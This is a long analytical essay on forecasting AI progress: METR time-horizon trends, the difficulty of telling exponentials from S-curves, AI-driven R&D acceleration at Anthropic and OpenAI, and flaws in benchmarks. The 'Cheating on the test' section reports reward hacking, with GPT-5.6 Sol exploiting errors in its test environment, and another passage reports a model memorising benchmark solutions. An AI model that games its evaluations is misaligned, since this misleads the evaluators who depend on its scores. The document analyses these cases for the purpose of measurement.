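| 2 times as much | 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | Exponential |
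| 1.5 times as much | 1.71 | 6, 4.5, 3.4, 2.5 | Accelerates |

Growth is exponential only if the two forces balance exactly. In the accelerating case, growth is hyperbolic, and any number of doublings would fit within 24 months.

Forethought estimates that the efficiency of language models was doubling about every six months, a compromise between about eight months for training them and about four for running them. It judges that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which would put r above 1. Ho describes the published estimates of r as very uncertain, with some above 1 and some below. He thinks some are too low because they assume software improves only threefold a year. But if much of the improvement in software came from larger training runs, AI researchers with a fixed number of chips could not repeat it.

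Forethought discusses two further problems caused by fixed hardware. It limits how many experiments can run at once, however many AI researchers there are, and training each new model can take months. Forethought argues that more efficient software also reduces the compute needed for experiments and training runs. It expects these bottlenecks to slow progress but not necessarily to prevent an acceleration.

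Uneven progress could also end an acceleration early. Cunningham and colleagues consider a model whose training involves two necessary processes, only one of which AI can improve. Suppose each uses 50 units of compute. Making one process 10 times as efficient reduces the total from 100 units to 55. Making it 100 times as efficient reduces the total only to 50.5, and further improvements to that process can't bring the total below 50. Growth would speed up, then stall until AI could improve the other process as well.

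### How strong the feedback is now

Current AI mostly assists human researchers, so a gain in efficiency raises research effort by a much smaller proportion. Cunningham and colleagues therefore divide the feedback into three links and multiply their strengths. If the product is greater than 1, growth in capabilities can accelerate even if outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute, stay constant.

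They estimate that the return to research is about 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Each 2.72-fold gain in efficiency raises the ECI by about 6.5 points, as does the same gain in compute. The product therefore exceeds 1 if each ECI point raises research effort by more than about 15% (1 divided by 6.5). Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research over 15% more productive.

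Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. By 2026, Anthropic engineers reported in a company survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is a compound increase of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the effect, which would make the feedback weaker still. But they expect the feedback to strengthen, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

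Their conclusion depends on the disputed growth of algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency grows 10-fold a year, as Ho believes, and research inputs only triple, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which the estimated 9% would exceed. Faster growth in research inputs raises the threshold, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), two of the co-authors call the calculation very loose and say they cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

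The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that less than twice the current strength would be enough. Different assumptions about how much AI raises productivity could explain much of this difference. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. With those numbers instead of the engineers' fourfold gain, the feedback would have to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger.

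The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are also sceptical. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that they found AI progress has sped up, but each unit of progress has cost more than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This supports the model's assumption of diminishing returns, but it doesn't show whether AI can overcome them.

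Reports of how much work AI already does are hard to convert into research speed. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. If that 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74). The real effect could be larger, because Claude also assists with much of the rest, or smaller, because supervising it takes time.

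The amount of code is an even more indirect measure. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this that each researcher's effective output more than doubled, if a line of code is still worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

### Outside evidence from Anthropic

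In September 2026, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. METR's researchers worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. Their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), however, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times.

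On the main measurement, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers, but regards that number as very uncertain. Staff using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR gave this little weight because the answers came from quick Slack polls and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

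These findings weaken Naam's argument that progress showed no sign of accelerating, but they come from data that outsiders cannot check. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that publishing this evidence would risk giving other developers a roadmap for going faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

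The comparison could exaggerate the change. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The result also relies on unreleased models, which raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. The blogger thezvi accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump in 2026 and otherwise no change in pace.

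Anthropic's position has moved since September. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that, days before METR published its findings, the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but says it is plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

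AI could double the pace of progress without sustaining it. If AI made researchers twice as productive and then stopped getting better at research, progress would speed up, then gradually slow again as improvements became harder to find. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion because it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

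According to Hyperdimensional, some critics of METR's study argue that spending on compute has grown even faster than Anthropic's capabilities. METR's finding about training compute does not fully answer this criticism, because experiments and AI assistants also use compute. An OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) reproduces shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. A hundredfold increase would bring that to about $60,000 a day.

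## Telling an exponential from an S-curve with few data points

A shortage of chips, money or new ideas would eventually turn exponential growth in time horizons into an S-curve. But current measurements are too imprecise for forecasters to tell the two curves apart until time horizons are a substantial fraction of the way to their ceiling.

### How far apart the curves are

Long before its inflection point t₀, the S-curve y = L/(1 + e^(−k(t−t₀))), with ceiling L, almost equals the exponential L·e^(k(t−t₀)). Dividing the S-curve by this exponential gives an exact relation:

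S-curve = exponential × (1 − y/L)

When the S-curve reaches 10% of its ceiling, it is 10% below the exponential. When it reaches its inflection point, at half its ceiling, the exponential is twice as high.

METR's measurements are hardly precise enough to show even a twofold gap between a model's result and the trend. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, was 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. If an exponential trend had predicted 640 minutes, twice the estimate, the prediction would still have fallen within that interval.

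Averaging several measurements gives more information than a single one because random errors partly cancel out. On a logarithmic scale, the interval for Opus 4.5 corresponds to a standard error of about 0.37. Detecting the gap between the exponential and the S-curve at two standard errors would require averaging about (2 × 0.37 / ln(1 − y/L))² such measurements.

| Time before the inflection point | Share of the ceiling reached (and gap to the exponential) | Measurements needed |
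|---|---|---|
| 3.2 doubling times | 10% | about 50 |
| 2 doubling times | 20% | about 11 |
| 1 doubling time | 33% | 3 or 4 |
| None | 50% | 1 or 2 |

METR's data contain only eight state-of-the-art models from the 14 months between September 2024 and November 2025, so nobody could collect 50 in time. The table is also too optimistic because it treats the exponential as known exactly. In practice, the forecaster has to fit it to the same few models, and the fitted line tilts to absorb part of the bend. The table also treats the errors as independent, although all the models attempt the same tasks and a flawed task can affect every one of them.

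A close fit to an exponential is therefore weak evidence against a bend. METR's straight line through the logarithms of the horizons had an R² of 0.98 (it accounted for 98% of their variation). But suppose 15 models, released at equal intervals over twelve doubling times, follow an S-curve exactly, and the last one is at the inflection point. A straight line through their logarithms would still have an R² of about 0.997. The last model is a factor of two below the early exponential trend, but the total rise is so large that this barely affects R².

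Fitting an S-curve directly does not solve the problem. If the latest model is at 10% of the ceiling, its result is 10% below the exponential, and if it is at 1%, its result is 1% below. Measurements with twofold errors cannot distinguish these cases, though one ceiling is ten times as high as the other. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives this as a reason for not using S-curves, because small differences in data from only the left side of the curve produce "wildly different asymptotes". METR also says it has seen no sign of growth slowing. These are good reasons not to forecast a particular ceiling, but they don't show that the ceiling is far away.

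### METR's series and its doubling times

METR published the values for the first four models below in January 2026 and the other two later that year.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
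| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |

The growth is obvious, but its estimated rate depends on the start date of the fit. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), noted that its seven-month doubling time might have shortened since 2024. In the January 2026 data, growth was similar over the whole period but much faster in recent years. The last column of the next table extends each trend for three years from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, using a 40-hour working week and a 2,000-hour working year.

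| Start of the fit | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 200 days | 3.5-fold | 6 weeks |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold | 10 months |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 13 years |

All three trends are exponential and describe the same models, but their forecasts for late 2028 differ by a factor of more than 100. A later start date excludes a period when companies trained models differently, but it also leaves fewer models, so one unusually good or bad result affects the slope more.

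The fit since 2019 also combines results from two sets of tasks. When METR (2026) introduced its current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, and some, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. METR also found that the trend was sensitive to the mix of tasks.

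In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted curves from becoming too extreme. The correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. This hardly changes the doubling time: if the last model's horizon in a two-year series falls by 20% and the first model's stays the same, an 89-day doubling time becomes about 93 days. But an S-curve is also 20% below its early exponential trend two doubling times before its inflection point. Comparing new, corrected values with old, uncorrected ones could therefore show a bend that came entirely from the change in method.

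The shortage of long tasks causes larger errors. To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, but the best models now fail few of its tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that its original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. With more long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the suite's 31 long tasks, and it calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

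The estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon was already very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour almost a year earlier, so horizons doubled about every five months if Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5 hours, and about every two months if it was 66. Some or all of the acceleration that many people saw in this result could therefore be measurement noise.

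Errors that affect all tasks alike distort the trend less. METR treats the time a human needs for each task as exactly known, even when it comes from a few successful attempts or an expert's guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for this uncertainty widened the confidence intervals by 14%, and that counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number shifts the line on a logarithmic plot without changing its slope.

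If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the times recorded for those tasks would be too short compared with those for easy tasks. The newest models' horizons would then be too low, and true growth would be faster than it appears. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias with the public data.

### The S-curves of Ge, Bastani and Bastani

Ge and colleagues used METR's data to argue that growth in AI time horizons had already passed its inflection point. They took the 15 models that METR counted as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and used the horizons from METR's older suite of 170 tasks. They fitted a single S-curve to these, choosing its height, steepness and date to minimise the squared errors in the horizons. Its inflection point fell on 6 June 2025. METR's original paper had also fitted an S-curve, but with an inflection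 point far in the future.

They also proposed a model with two technologies:

h = γ₁ · b(t) · (1 + γ₂ · r(t))

Here h is the time horizon of a model released at time t. The S-curve b(t) describes the base language model and r(t) describes reasoning training. For models without reasoning training, the last factor is 1. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the size of each contribution. Ge and colleagues estimated all of these from the models' successes and failures on METR's tasks. The base curve had its inflection on 21 November 2024, two months after o1-preview came out. The reasoning curve was still speeding up when they wrote in February 2026, and its inflection was due on 6 June that year.

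Multiplication is essential to their argument, and they prove a theorem about it. Take k identical S-curves, each with a ceiling of 1 and an inflection point a fixed interval α after the one before:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα), with α at least 2

Here x is time and σ is the logistic function. The growth rate of a product is the sum of its factors' growth rates. Before the first inflection point, all k curves grow at a rate of about 1, so the product grows exponentially, like e^(kx). As the curves level off one by one, k − 1 are still growing, then k − 2, and so on. After the last inflection point, f lies between 1/4 and 1 and can't rise much further. A forecaster who looked at the product before that point would see rapid growth with no obvious end.

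The theorem fits METR's series less well than this suggests. Under the theorem, the growth rate drops each time a curve levels off, but METR's doubling times have become shorter. With three curves and an initial doubling time of four months, for example, the doubling time would lengthen to six months and then to twelve before growth stopped.

Ge and colleagues' fitted formula avoids this problem. In the theorem, every technology contributes to growth from the beginning, whereas in the fitted formula, the factor 1 + γ₂·r(t) stays close to 1 until reasoning training takes off, then rises and levels off. If technologies of this kind arrived more and more often, growth would accelerate. A succession of S-curves is thus compatible with almost any past trend. The forecast depends on the assumption that no further breakthrough comes, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot settle this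 with their data.

### Why the single S-curve fitted so well

The early inflection date comes largely from how Ge and colleagues measured errors. If a curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of 8 minutes instead of 4, it is wrong by a factor of two, but the squared error is only 16. If it misses GPT-5's 137 minutes by 10%, the squared error is about 188. A small relative error on a new model therefore counts far more than a large one on an old model. As a result, the S-curve mainly describes the eight models since September 2024, whose horizons rise in nearly a straight line on a linear axis. Whether the earlier horizons grew exponentially has almost no effect on the fit.

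METR fits the logarithms of the time horizons, so an error by a factor of two counts the same for every model. This is a better way to test for exponential growth than fitting the raw horizons, because exponential growth multiplies the horizon by the same factor in each equal period, and METR's uncertainty is roughly proportional to the horizon. But it gives models from 2019 as much influence as recent ones, and a straight line can miss a change that affects only the last few models.

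Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential. If these figures are in square minutes, as their size suggests, the typical errors are about 5 and 18 minutes. The comparison favours the S-curve because Ge and colleagues fitted it to minimise mean squared error, while METR fitted its exponential to minimise a different measure of error.

When Ge and colleagues replaced the two S-curves with exponentials, the error was 2,875, more than eight times that of METR's single exponential. Yet METR's curve is a special case of that formula, with γ₂ close to zero, so the formula could have matched or beaten it if it had been fitted with the same aim. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair. They also tested each curve on the same models they had used to fit it, and their formulas had more adjustable numbers than METR's, as they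 note.

### How the fitted ceilings compare with later models

New models provide a better test. Ge and colleagues do not state the ceiling of their single S-curve, but it is twice the curve's value at the inflection point. According to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 92 minutes on METR's older suite, and xAI's Grok 4, released in July, had a horizon of 110 minutes. This puts the curve near 100 minutes at its inflection point in early June, and its ceiling at about 200 minutes.

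METR measured horizons of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, but it used the newer suite, which tends to give strong models longer horizons. GPT-5's horizon, for example, rose 56% with the change of suite, from 137 minutes to 214. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion brings it to about 310 minutes, or just over five hours.

Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes, was already slightly above the curve's ceiling of 310 minutes. Ge and colleagues did not include it among their 15 models, although METR had added it to its chart in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on their paper. Opus 4.5 alone does not refute the curve, since its interval extends well below the ceiling. Even Opus 4.6 could just fit, because its interval begins at 300 minutes. But three models in a row at or above the ceiling are much harder to explain, especially when the estimates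 keep rising. The single S-curve was wrong, or at least its ceiling was much too low.

The model with two technologies lasted longer. Its projection stays close to METR's seven-month trend until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off. Extending that trend from GPT-5's 137 minutes gives a horizon of six to seven hours in July. The reasoning curve would then be about halfway to its ceiling and the base curve well past its midpoint, so their product could rise to little more than twice its July value. The horizon could therefore reach at most about 15 hours on the older suite, or very roughly 23 on the newer one.

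METR's results from November 2026 appear to exceed that limit. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents an updated plot. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review report, says that METR added much longer tasks and that growth remains exponential on work that a program can check. Models were weaker on tasks that require judgement.

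Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for the claim that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is 40 hours, about 7.5 times Opus 4.5's horizon. Astra came out a little over nine months after Opus 4.5, so horizons would have doubled about every 3.2 months. This is only a rough check, because the 40-hour figure is second-hand and the two horizons come from different suites. Still, the 40-hour figure would have to be far off for the true horizon to be only 23 hours.

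Someone who favours staggered S-curves could answer that another breakthrough has arrived since Ge and colleagues did their analysis. That may be true, but a theory can't be proved wrong if it adds an S-curve whenever growth continues. It is testable only if its proponents specify in advance which technology will level off and when.

### Does the trend already include future breakthroughs?

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a reason to expect neither a bend nor a jump. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, he argues that improvements in the practice environments used for RL are "already priced into the existing trend". Better environments had probably produced much of the progress of late 2024 and 2025, so further improvements of the same kind would be needed just to keep the trend going. He was responding to some people in the field who argued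 in 2025 that companies had done RL on poor environments and that progress would leap ahead once they had good ones.

Greenblatt applies this to AI progress in general. A straight line on a logarithmic plot is the sum of many advances, several of which looked huge to the people who made them. Without new ones, the line would have bent long ago. Researchers keep finding them because the effort they put in grows exponentially. He would take a lack of promising ideas as a sign of a coming slowdown.

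The same reasoning applies to mistakes in training. Companies often bungle their largest runs because each is bigger than any before and may use new hardware. Greenblatt doubts the jump that some people expect once companies become more competent, because by the time they have mastered one scale, they have moved on to the next. He also estimates that even a fourfold gain in effective compute would add only about half a year of progress.

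Greenblatt counts perhaps two advances in roughly the past 20 years that broke the trend: deep learning at scale, beginning with the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012, and perhaps the scaling of pre-training that began with GPT-1. This suggests about one per decade, though he would also accept one every 7 or 20 years. He thinks RL and reasoning models probably pushed progress somewhat above the trend in 2025 but did not break it.

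Ge and colleagues treat reasoning as an exceptional advance that needs a successor for growth to continue, while Greenblatt treats it as one of many advances that make up the trend. Their predictions differ most when there is no candidate for the next big technology. Growth should then stop soon according to Ge and colleagues, but Greenblatt thinks smaller improvements can sustain it as long as effort keeps growing. His argument therefore depends on inputs. If spending or compute slowed, new advances should slow too, and the past trend would no longer be a guide. He also concedes that the trend could turn out to be an S-curve or faster than exponential.

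His own forecast has been too low so far. He extrapolated that within three years AI would complete half of easily checked, self-contained, month-long tasks. Starting from GPT-5's 137 minutes, the horizon would have to double about every six months, reaching 10 or 11 hours by September 2026, or perhaps 17 on the newer suite. The reported horizon of a working week is more than twice even the higher figure. His argument correctly implied that growth would not stall after the first gains from RL, but it gave little reason to expect growth to speed up.

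### The case for acceleration

Apart from METR's small set of tasks, the main evidence of an acceleration is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024, when the index's growth rate rose by roughly 90%, from about 8 points a year to 15. A date like this comes from fitting two straight lines instead of one and finding where they meet. The second line always improves the fit somewhat, so the finding depends on whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. Lewis's objection about the benchmarks that were new at the time also applies.

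Later scores match the faster line but don't rise above it. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. GPT-5 scored 150 thirteen months before Astra, so the frontier rose by about 15 points a year. If growth had started to slow in mid-2025 or mid-2026, as Ge and colleagues' curves implied, the rate should have fallen by now. There is no second acceleration either. In May 2026, psychologist Gary Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* made the same point about Claude Mythos Preview, which looked extraordinary on METR's plot but was close to the trend on Epoch's broader index.

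Marcus also objects that METR's headline measure requires success only half the time. He writes that at 80% or 95%, the existing tasks still leave plenty of room for improvement. A stricter threshold would give METR more usable measurements of the best models, because each model's 80% point lies among shorter tasks, and the suite has more of those. That might make a bend easier to detect reliably, but METR says the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, so no bend has shown up yet. For 99%, METR would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

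An acceleration is about as hard to confirm as a slowdown. If two horizons start at the same length and one doubles every 89 days while the other doubles every 131 days, they take about nine months to differ by a factor of two. METR's finding that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 therefore depends heavily on the newest models. The finding still surprised people who knew the earlier data well. As thezvi recalls, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

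Evidence from work inside a company suggests a similar growth rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that from March to October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The odds of success rose 2.9-fold and 3.6-fold, respectively. In Hilton's model, where the odds double each time the horizon does, this means the horizon doubled every 3.8 to 4.6 months. But the horizon would be only a few hours, compared with the working week reported for METR's tasks.

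In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's data differently. He finds that the length of task its agents complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts, and he concludes that forecasts based on that trend are badly misleading. His point about the level is well supported, but four months is too short to establish a slower growth rate. The trend's doubling time is about four months, so it predicts one doubling in that period, and even zero growth would fall short of the prediction by only a factor of two.

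## Benchmark scores and general capability

The best models of 2026 reportedly have a time horizon of about a working week on METR's software tasks, but the horizon seems to be only a few hours on the research tasks that OpenAI's staff give their agents. Both figures may be right, because a model can be much better at test tasks than at the work they are meant to represent. If that difference grows, test scores rise faster than the ability they are meant to measure.

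### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers cannot observe a personality trait directly and have to infer it from answers to questions. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies the concept to language models and divides a benchmark into the ability it is meant to measure, the tasks, and the scoring rule. GSM8K, for example, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its tasks are primary-school word problems, and an answer counts only if it exactly matches the correct one.

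A benchmark's tasks may cover only part of the ability it is meant to measure. Much of the public evidence on returns to RL comes from the AIME, an American mathematics contest that forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. As Bean and colleagues point out, success on such problems does not predict how a model will handle larger numbers. Scores may also depend on things unrelated to the ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) cites several studies in which rephrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, shifted scores drastically.

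Few benchmark designers check for such problems thoroughly. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The review covers papers up to 2024, so it predates most current tests for agents. Its categories also leave room for judgement, and two experts reading the same paper agreed only moderately.

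A flawed test can still give the right growth rate. Suppose a score S equals the true ability A multiplied by a factor v, which stands for everything that inflates or deflates the score. Then

yearly growth of S = yearly growth of v × yearly growth of A

where each growth is a multiple, such as 2 for a doubling. If v stays the same, score and ability grow equally fast, however wrong the score is. But if ability doubles in a year while v rises by half, the score triples. What matters for a forecast is therefore whether the inflation changes from one model to the next.

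### Faulty tests and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified was long the standard test of programming ability. Each of its 500 problems is based on a bug or feature request that programmers had already dealt with in one of 12 open-source projects. The model receives the description and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change that passes hidden tests. OpenAI selected the problems in 2024 from a larger set of uneven quality, after three experts had checked each candidate.

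In the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, which looks like the top of an S-curve. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Most often, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. One test required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so many correct solutions failed.

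That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the set. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best models, at 80.9%, were already close to this limit, so the faulty problems may explain much of the slowdown.

Leaked answers have the opposite effect. The problems and their solutions are public, and AI companies train on public code. When OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all three reproduced the original solution or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one, the tests required an option that the description left out, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the option from the project's release notes. Memorization may not explain all 31 successes, but they add 6.2 percentage points to the model's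 score, slightly more than the six-month gain.

OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. Scores on the newer test rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, with no sign of levelling off. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public problems are also broken. An automated filter flagged 286 problems. AI agents supervised by a researcher confirmed 200 as broken, and engineers, with five reviewing each problem, confirmed 249.

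If all the broken problems were impossible, no model could score much more than 70%, so the model that scored 80.3% must have passed roughly a third of them or more. Some of the broken problems were too easy, because their tests barely checked the requested feature and let incomplete solutions pass. Copying may also explain some of the passes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. OpenAI no longer recommends the test.

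A curve fitted to SWE-bench Verified scores would have suggested that progress in programming was nearly over, while one fitted to SWE-bench Pro scores would have suggested that ability more than tripled within a year. Neither slope is a usable estimate of how fast programming ability grew.

### The software around the model

A model takes a test through a harness, a program that presents the task, carries out the model's actions and determines what the model can remember. Changing the harness can affect the score more than switching to a new model, as results on ARC-AGI-3 show. This benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people needed, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that the model solved half the games.

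ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses on the same games. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features OpenAI built for its own models.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
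|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | about $26,000 | about $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | about $41,000 | about $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | about $38,000 | about $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | about $50,000 | about $23,000 |

Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter at the lowest reasoning setting than with the Standard harness at the highest, and it cost less. More reasoning did not always raise the score within the Standard harness either, where Astra did worse with low reasoning effort than with none.

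The reason became clear in July, when OpenAI investigated the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old moves raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to a sixth. OpenAI has an interest in reporting the higher score, but it also uses these settings in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, so that score better reflects the system its customers use.

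ARC Prize now reports both results. It considers the Standard harness the fairer comparison between companies and thinks a future general AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Either harness can show progress over time if it stays the same. The comparison that spread after Astra's launch set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the lower figure came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW's own coverage had made the same mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, 55 percentage points above Sol. The remaining 37 points of the gap came from changing the harness.

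Someone interested in what AI products can do might still want to count those 37 points, since better harnesses help users. Brundage faced a similar choice when Ape-X passed his Atari forecast using far more hardware and data. Forecasters have to decide beforehand whether their claim is about the model or about everything a company builds around it.

### Cheating on the test

If a model finds a fault in the program that scores it during RL, it can earn the reward without doing the task, as one robot arm did when it tipped over a block instead of lifting it. This is called reward hacking, and models do it in tests as well as in training.

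METR (2026) ran into the problem when it measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited errors in the test environment or used a strategy that the task did not allow. It detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. The measured horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating attempts. The last column below shows the doubling time that each treatment would imply, starting from the 320 minutes METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5 seven months earlier.

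| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | about 6.5 months |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | just under 2 months |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | | less than 6 weeks |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. That may be too strict, because a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting cheating as success is clearly too generous, and excluding those attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model. METR does not consider any of the three resulting estimates robust. It also suspects that the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so a small change in wording could alter the trend.

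METR instead judged Sol's capabilities using other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. This approach is sensible for assessing a model's risks, but it is circular for studying growth. If METR believes a result because it is close to the trend, the result can't also be evidence that the trend has continued.

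### Training on what is easy to check

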